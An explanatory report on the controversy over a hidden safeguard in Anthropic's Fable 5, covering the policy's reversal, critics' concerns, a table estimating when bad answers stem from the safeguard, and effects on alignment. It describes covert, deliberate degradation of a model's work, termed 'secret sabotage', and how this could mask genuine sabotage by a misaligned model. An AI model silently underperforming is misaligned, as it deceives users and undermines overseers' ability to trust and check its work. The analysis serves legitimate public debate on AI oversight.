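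However, hiding the safeguard works only if its targets don't notice that the answers have got worse. A company that trains large models can run the code Fable 5 writes, measure its speed, and compare it with code from another model. Students and small academic groups have less equipment and experience to check the code. The hidden safeguard might therefore have misled them more reliably than the well-funded developers it was aimed at.

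### The reversal

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic apologised and said that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff".

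Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Its apps now send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. When developers use the model through their own software, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers. It accepted that more users would lose access to the stronger model for some harmless requests so that all of them would know when this happened.

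### Whether Anthropic used steering vectors

Anthropic's published account does not make clear which methods the company used. The original card listed steering vectors as one of three examples, but the words "methods such as" mean there could have been others. The revised card says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That could describe a steering vector, a set of extra weights switched on for flagged requests, or arguably a rewritten prompt.

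Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, which fits a method that interferes with the model's computation better than one that only edits its instructions. But steering and added weights both interfere with the computation, so the failures don't point to steering in particular.

Anthropic did deploy some version of the hidden safeguard, because the revised card compares "the version of these safeguards we launched" with the unmodified model. It probably ran for about two days, although Anthropic has not given the hour of the switch. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of the share of traffic that all the hidden methods together would affect, and Anthropic did not say how much of that, if any, would involve steering. Mowshowitz saw many people on Twitter confidently claim that the true rate must have been much higher, but users could not check either figure.

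The revised card says that Anthropic replaced the initial safeguards with the visible ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is consistent with this. It says that when a classifier on a released Anthropic model is triggered, either a weaker model takes over or the system stops the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, requests blocked because they concerned AI research went to Claude Opus 5. This is evidence that the visible approach lasted at least until September, but it does not show what Anthropic does with later versions such as Fable 5.2.

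### Concealment

The most common complaint was that Anthropic would not tell users when it was limiting the model. A separate Fortune (2026) article reported that critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov described the result as a model that would "silently sabotage its own performance". The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

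Anthropic had told the public that some requests would get weaker answers, but it would not tell users which ones. This makes the charge of secrecy less serious than if journalists had discovered the practice. Mowshowitz still objected that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in the system card. A customer who read only the launch post would have thought that the safeguards came with a notice.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company makes its models worse at some things without telling users, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. Such training usually applies to everyone who uses the model, so an outside tester can discover it and warn others. But Fable 5's hidden safeguard applied only to requests that a classifier picked out, so two people could use what seemed to be the same model and receive work of different quality.

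This objection applies to all three methods Anthropic named. A secretly altered prompt would mislead a user as much as a steering vector would. The switch to visible fallbacks largely answered the objection, although Lambert wrote that the quick change did not fully restore trust.

### Telling steering from error

Deliberately weakened work also looks like the ordinary mistakes language models make, particularly on hard technical tasks. An engineer who gets a slow training program from Fable 5 cannot tell from the program whether it was weakened on purpose.

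The engineer can estimate how likely the safeguard is to be responsible. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers on the subject are bad and that the safeguard spoils every answer it affects. If it affects a share s of the user's requests, the chance that a given bad answer is due to the safeguard is

s / [s + 0.05(1 − s)]

| Share of the user's requests affected | Chance that a bad answer is due to the safeguard |
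|---|---|
| 0.03% (Anthropic's estimate for all traffic) | 0.6% |
| 3% (a targeted organisation that uses Claude heavily) | 38% |
| 30% (a targeted organisation with average use) | 90% |

So a typical user who blamed the safeguard would almost always be wrong, while a user at a targeted organisation might usually be right. Users could not tell which group they were in, because Anthropic did not tell organisations that its classifier had flagged them.

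Obvious checks would not have helped much. Asking again would probably have set off the safeguard again, and models also tend to repeat ordinary mistakes on problems that are hard for them, so a repeated error would not have been a clear sign of steering. Asking the model whether someone had steered it would also have been unreliable, since Claude Opus 4.1 missed most of the injections in Lindsey's experiments.

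Mowshowitz's main argument against the policy was this uncertainty. If people at 10% or 50% of organisations start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks strange, the harm is far greater than one would expect from the 0.03% figure. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often, because at worst the user would get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is still a good model.

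Understanding AI reports a worry that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. A visible fallback can also distort a benchmark score, but the researcher can see why. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. If a hidden safeguard had weakened those attempts instead, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have underestimated the underlying model's abilities.

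### Competition

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that Anthropic had presented the restriction as a safety measure when it looked far more like a way to protect the company's lead. Hiding the restriction strengthened this suspicion. For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic used a classifier and told users when it triggered, and Lambert asked why it didn't do the same for AI research.

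Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. If the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, he argued on X, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. The others could then catch up, but the frontier would not advance. The proposal would work only if any company that overtook the leader accepted the same rule, and it ignores Anthropic's stated concern that rivals with weaker safeguards will catch up. But Howard had identified a real asymmetry, since Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily research, and the safeguard slowed competitors without slowing Anthropic.

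Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was entitled to stop competitors from using its product to build rival models, for commercial as well as safety reasons. But he noticed a tension in the card between Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 was well short of its threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research and its view that the model was useful enough to rivals to justify a new restriction. Both can be true because the threshold is very high, but a reader might reasonably ask for more explanation.

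This objection applies even after the reversal, because Anthropic still limits help with frontier model development. Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limits but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### Effects on the model

Steering can have unintended effects, as the experiments on open models showed. If Anthropic did steer Fable 5, the vector might also have weakened its refusals or made it less honest on the affected requests. The changelog for the revised card shows that Anthropic had considered such effects. On 11 June, Anthropic removed a footnote about "the alignment properties of models" with the earlier safeguards, saying it was no longer relevant. The changelog does not include what the footnote reported.

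Lambert wrote at the time that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". His complaint is about how the whole product treats its users, and it would hold even if the method had no side effects. There is no public evidence on whether the safeguard made the model more deceptive or more willing to do harm. Two days of use on a tiny share of traffic probably would not have revealed a subtle change, even to someone who knew which conversations to examine.

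Mowshowitz raised a more specific problem. The system card for Fable 5 lists the risk that it might undermine research at other AI developers as one of the dangers of releasing it, but the hidden safeguard would have made the model do worse work for some of those developers on purpose.

The safeguard could also have made real sabotage harder to catch. Anthropic says that users would be fairly likely to notice the model taking steps towards serious harm, through its visible reasoning or its "clumsy or inexplicable actions", although it considers this only weak protection. Developers who know that the company may deliberately degrade the model's work on training systems might blame the safeguard for inexplicably bad work, and so dismiss the kind of evidence that would reveal a misaligned model.

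The card also reports that the reasoning failures in the early prototypes came with apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and internal probes, and reports that the launched version caused no more distress than the unmodified model. If that version used a steering vector, the vector itself could have shifted the probe readings, so they should be treated with some caution, though the outward signs provide a partial check.

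Anthropic also showed Claude models its internal documents on the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it.

Visibly falling back to another model also has side effects. In the tests for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, it made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the models that took over were less well aligned. But Anthropic had tested those models separately, and a user who sees the notice knows which one is answering.
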